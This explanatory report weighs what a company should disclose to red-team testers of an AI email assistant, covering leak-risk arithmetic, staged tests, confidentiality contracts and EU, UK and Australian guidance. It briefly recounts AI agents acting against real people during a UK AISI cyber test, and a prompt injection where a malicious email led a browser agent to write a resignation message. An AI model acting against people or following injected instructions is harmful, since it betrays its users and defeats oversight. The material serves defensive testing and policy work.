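The case for disclosure is strongest for the code because the company can repair most of the flaws a tester finds there. Its break-even chance is over 100%, so showing it to the tester would be worthwhile even if a leak were certain. The case for showing it doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If earlier reviews had already caught most of the flaws and the tester prevented only £2,000 of harm, the break-even chance would still be 33%.

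The system prompt does worse on both *F* and *T*. Rewording it won't reliably fix a flaw, so *F* is small. Rewording also won't reliably make a leaked copy useless, so *T* is long.

The company should decide separately whether to give testers the filter's scores and whether to give them a copy of the filter. Scores help testers during the test, and the company can cut off access to them when it ends, but it can't take back a leaked copy. If anyone can download the filter, attackers can already get it, so the company can name it freely and keep secret only the threshold it uses and any changes it has made.

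A briefing should not include passwords, because testers can attack from their own accounts. The company can freely explain the random markers around each email, since they expire before anyone could reuse them.

The company rents its model, so it doesn't have the weights or the training examples. At most, it can share the developer's test results, if its contract allows. The developer has a harder decision because it can't recall leaked weights and may keep the model in service for a long time. Having an auditor work on the developer's machines would avoid much of the risk.

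The rule leaves out the risk that the tester's report will leak. Suppose a tester who reads the prompt also finds an average of 0.5 flaws that the company can't fix, and a leaked description of each flaw would cause £60,000 of harm. With a 2% chance of a leak, the report adds £600 to the expected cost (0.5 × 0.02 × £60,000), compared with £240 for the prompt. The company should still disclose the prompt, since the total of £840 is well below £3,000, but it should protect the report more carefully than the prompt.

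### Government institutes, contractors, bounty hunters and the public

Suppose each person who receives the system prompt has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With one contractor, the chance of a leak is far below the 25% at which disclosure stops being worthwhile. With ten invited bug-bounty participants, it is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), which is still acceptable. With 200 participants, it is 98%, and the expected cost is nearly £11,800. A group that size would find more flaws than one contractor, but it would have to prevent about four times as much harm to justify that cost.

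| Recipient | What restrains them | What they could reasonably receive |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | An agreement with the developer and official security procedures | Unreleased filters, live scores and models without safeguards |
| Contracted tester | A contract, a fee and a reputation | Code, permissions, the system prompt and live scores |
| Invited bounty participants | Programme rules and the prospect of more invitations | A description of the defences, and perhaps the prompt |
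| Anyone who joins an open bounty | Programme rules | A description of the defences and the harms that earn a reward |
| The public | Nothing | The kinds of defence, their known limits and repaired flaws |

Government institutes have received the deepest access to commercial safeguards, but official status doesn't guarantee good controls. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. With help from NCSC, UK AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by October 1. Failing to contain agents is a different problem from losing a company's documents, but a company would want to know about either before sharing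 information with an institute.

These institutes concentrate on leading AI developers, so they are unlikely to be interested in one company's email assistant. For most companies, a contractor is the best recipient of confidential details, because the company can check the contractor's security and knows whom to ask if something leaks.

A company can also give an automated attack program full details of its defenses without disclosing them to outsiders. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (2025) reports that OpenAI built such a program for Atlas, its web browser with an AI agent, and said the program had found attack strategies that appeared in neither its human testing nor outside reports. An in-house program avoids the risk that a tester will leak the details, but the people who run it may share the designers' blind spots, as the inventors of Data Sentinel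 did with their own program.

### What OpenAI told the public about Atlas

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison asked for "a deep explanation" of how it would avoid prompt injection. As far as he could tell, the main defence was expecting users to watch everything the agent did. The launch post mostly referred readers to the July system card for ChatGPT Agent, a different product.

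Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied in a public post the day after the launch. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted the post at length and called it the most detailed account he had seen. Stuckey acknowledged that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem and that attackers would put a lot of time and money into exploiting it. The defenses he listed were attacks by OpenAI's testers, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping filters, and a rapid response to new attacks. He also described two features visible to users: a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a watch mode, in which it pauses on sensitive sites if the user switches to something else.

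Of OpenAI's protections, Willison liked the rapid response, since OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users, though it comes too late for the first victims. He thought logged-out mode was very smart. He worried that layers of filters could create a false sense of security, and that logged-in mode left ordinary users with security decisions they weren't equipped to make. He also tried watch mode on GitHub and on an online banking site, and both times the agent kept going after he switched to another application. Either the feature had failed or OpenAI hadn't classed those sites as sensitive.

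Stuckey's post would have helped attackers very little, because it gave no prompts, rules or thresholds. It helped users more, with advice to stay logged out where possible and to give the agent narrow tasks on sites they trust. It also let an outsider check one of the claims within hours. OpenAI published all this a day after the launch, so leaving it out of the launch post can't have protected much.

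Explaining the defences didn't persuade everyone that they worked. Willison remained sceptical of browser agents in general. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a post by the security blogger mbgsec, praised Stuckey's openness but argued that more training and long lists of bad prompts wouldn't solve the problem.

OpenAI went further that December in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company uses its attack program to find and patch flaws. In one example, recounted by Dataconomy, the program put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent wrote a resignation message instead. After an update, the agent detected the injection and warned the user. Publishing a repaired attack carries little risk if the repair also stops similar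 attacks, but the company can't be sure that it does.

### A test in stages

A staged test lets the company learn what an uninformed attacker can do and still benefit from an informed tester. In a bank's threat-led test, the testers also get help only after trying without it, but in a staged test the company plans each release of information in advance.

The costs in the table assume the same hypothetical tester as before, who charges £1,000 a day. The tester has 24 combinations of entry point and harmful action to cover and can try three a day.

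| Stage | What the tester has | Time and fee | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Permission to attack | 5 days, £5,000 | What a stranger can discover and do, and whether security staff notice |
| Described | The kinds of defence, and everything the assistant reads and can do | 2 days, £2,000 | What an attacker with a good general account of the system can do |
| Prompts and rules | The text of both | 3 days, £3,000 | How much damage a leak of the text might do |
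| Fully informed | Live scores, switches for each defence, and the code | 4 days, £4,000 | Which layer stops each attack, and which flaws are hard to see from outside |
| Report | All the results | 1 day, £1,000 | – |

The tester spends four days of the uninformed stage mapping the assistant and one day attacking it, covering three combinations. The next two stages each cover six more, after a day of reading the prompts and rules. In the last stage, the tester spends a day retrying earlier failures and three days on the remaining nine combinations. The company pays £15,500, including £500 for preparing the documents. A fully informed test would cover the same 24 combinations for £10,500, so the company pays £5,000 more to learn what less informed attackers can do.

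Only one or two managers should know about the uninformed stage. Once it is over, the company can tell its security staff, who can help interpret the results.

Suppose the attacks work for none of the first three combinations, one of the next six, one of the six after that and four of the last nine. The overall success rate is six out of 24, or 25%, but no real attacker has that mixture of knowledge. The report should therefore give the result for each stage separately, along with the time spent and the number of attempts. No successes in three combinations is also very weak evidence that strangers will fail.

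The increase from stage to stage doesn't show how much the information helped. By the last stage, the tester has also had ten days to get to know the assistant, and the remaining combinations might be easier. Retrying the earlier failures removes the difference in difficulty, because the combinations are the same. To account for the tester's added experience, the company could hire another tester of similar skill who is informed from the start, or run an attack program twice with the same number of attempts, once with the documents and once without. Nasr and colleagues did something similar when they attacked MELON.

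A company that has only ten days for testing should probably brief the tester on the first morning. It can still get some evidence about detection by having the tester resend the attacks from ordinary outside addresses at the end, without warning the security staff. The tester should resend the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, because a real attacker would also send emails that didn't work. This would take about a day, and it can't show how long a stranger would take to think of the attacks.

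After the company has made repairs, the tester can return for another day with attacks the company hasn't seen, as Apollo Research did for Anthropic.

### Protecting the details

Most companies start with a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, who must keep what they learn secret and take reasonable steps to protect it. Under one clause, the obligation ends two years after each disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI doesn't report how often anyone has broken these terms, so it's unclear how well they work. Confidentiality agreements also don't bind intruders, such as those who stole Mozilla's bug reports and FireEye's testing tools.

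Those two thefts are better evidence for keeping copies out of testers' hands. If a tester reads the system prompt on the company's machine, anyone who steals the tester's laptop won't find the prompt there, though the tester can still remember it or photograph the screen. Supervised access can also slow the work, because the tester can't rehearse on a private copy of the assistant. The company can solve this by setting up a copy itself and letting the tester attack it. Limiting requests would then make it harder to reconstruct the filter from its scores.

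The tester should also have separate credentials that open only a test mailbox containing an invented price list. If someone steals them, the company loses nothing confidential and can cancel them. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The case for this safeguard is strong, though it rests more on how passwords work than on any experiment.

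After the test, the company should replace every password, access token and fixed marker that the tester might have seen. This is the most reliable of the safeguards because a cancelled password stops working no matter who has it, but it doesn't protect the system prompt or the filter.

Logs can record who opened the prompt, when they opened it and how many attacks they sent. They can help the company trace a leak, though they don't prevent one, and they provide the attempt counts for a staged test. UK AISI's real-time monitoring also lets staff step in while a test is running, but UK AISI had only just introduced it and had no results to report.

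Logging can also interfere with a tester's independence. If the company reads every failed attack as it arrives, it can patch those particular attacks before the tester finishes, and the final result will look better than it should. OpenAI has offered some assessors an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. The email company could log access to its documents but agree not to look at the attacks until the tester reports them, except in an emergency. The security staff would need an exception during the uninformed stage, which depends on them seeing the emails.

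A public report can leave out working attacks, the wording of rules and any flaws that haven't been fixed. Whether this protects the company depends on how much of the missing information readers can reconstruct. The company could check by giving the draft to an attack program and measuring whether the program succeeds more often with the draft than without it. This check would cost little compared with the test itself.

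### When confidentiality silences the tester

A contract that protects the prompt can also let the company suppress an embarrassing result. Under the excerpts from OpenAI's contract, assessors need OpenAI's written approval to publish research based on their work. Confidential information includes the assessors' own findings and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, never makes payment depend on the results, and has approved reports by several organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. But the excerpts set no deadline for its approval and don't limit its reasons for refusing.

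Leaving out the terms of a tester's access matters as much as leaving out the flaws they found. A report that no attack succeeded is stronger evidence of security if the tester had the code and live scores than if they had two days and no documents. Readers can't tell which was the case if the tester can't describe the access they received. Anthropic's account of 720 unsuccessful attempts left readers with much the same problem.

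Publication rights can solve most of this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, provides a model. Companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models after release and publish what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, or longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

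The email company could write similar terms into an ordinary testing contract. The tester could publish after six weeks, and the company could remove working attacks, passwords and the text of its rules, but not the success rates, the tester's conclusions or the description of their access. Someone both sides had chosen in advance could settle disagreements about a passage. Flaws that can't be repaired are the hardest case, because they will still be unsafe to describe in full after six weeks. The tester could still report that such a flaw exists and what an attacker could do with it, so that people can decide whether to use the assistant.

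### Current rules and guidance

None of the AI-specific documents below obliges the email company to explain its defences to a tester.

| Document | Legal status | Whom it covers | What it provides on testers' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Evaluators receive the system prompt and other details as appropriate |
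| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary | Developers and users of AI systems generally | Recommends independent testers, without specifying what to tell them |
| Australian guidance on AI testing environments | Advice | Organisations that test AI for cyber security work | Covers containing the AI during a test |

The EU code is the most specific but has the narrowest reach. The AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as an adequate voluntary tool for meeting duties under the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about five to 15 companies. The chapter covers models, not products like the email assistant.

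A developer that signs must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate the model before release. They should receive what their method requires, which may include the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier results, the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, twice as long as the email company's ten-day test. Evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

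These evaluations concern large-scale risks, four of which every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, major cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Prompt injection isn't one of the four, but where a developer relies on safeguards, evaluators must check whether those safeguards withstand deliberate attacks.

The European Commission's chapter also sets a different level of detail for each audience. The developer gives the EU's AI Office the system prompt and a full report on the model, removing nothing unless national security law requires it. The developer also publishes a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken its defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. A smaller company could copy this arrangement, with its board or a major customer in place of the AI Office.

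The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers systems like the email assistant. To comply, an organisation must test its system before putting it into service and publish a policy on how outsiders can report flaws. The code also recommends that organisations use independent testers with relevant skills, and that developers document their guardrails, record changes to system prompts and share their test findings with the companies that use their models. The email company could cite that last recommendation when it asks its model's developer for results.

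Under a stronger provision of the code, a developer that can't resolve a security threat shall tell the companies that use the system, and those companies shall tell their users. The email assistant's users are the company's own employees, who could then take more care with mail from strangers.

For example, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends that an organisation with a chatbot hire accredited penetration testers, add indirect prompt injection through uploaded PDF files to the annual test, and check whether the chatbot's replies reveal its prompt templates. Like the code, the guide lets the organisation choose between a black-box and a white-box test.

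The UK code has since become the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI released in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reports that the UK code will change to match it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as a set of minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. A customer could bind the email company to the standard by writing it into a contract.

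Australia's ASD guidance deals with a different danger, which arises when organisations test what AI can do in cyber security, especially if the AI can run code or reach networks and the testers have weakened its safeguards. It advises these organisations to consider how the AI might misuse its access, to limit its permissions and to practise shutting it down, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It doesn't cover the security of products already in use. For those, separate advice from ASD (2026), published in July, recommends regular adversarial testing of AI agents and thorough logs of what they do.
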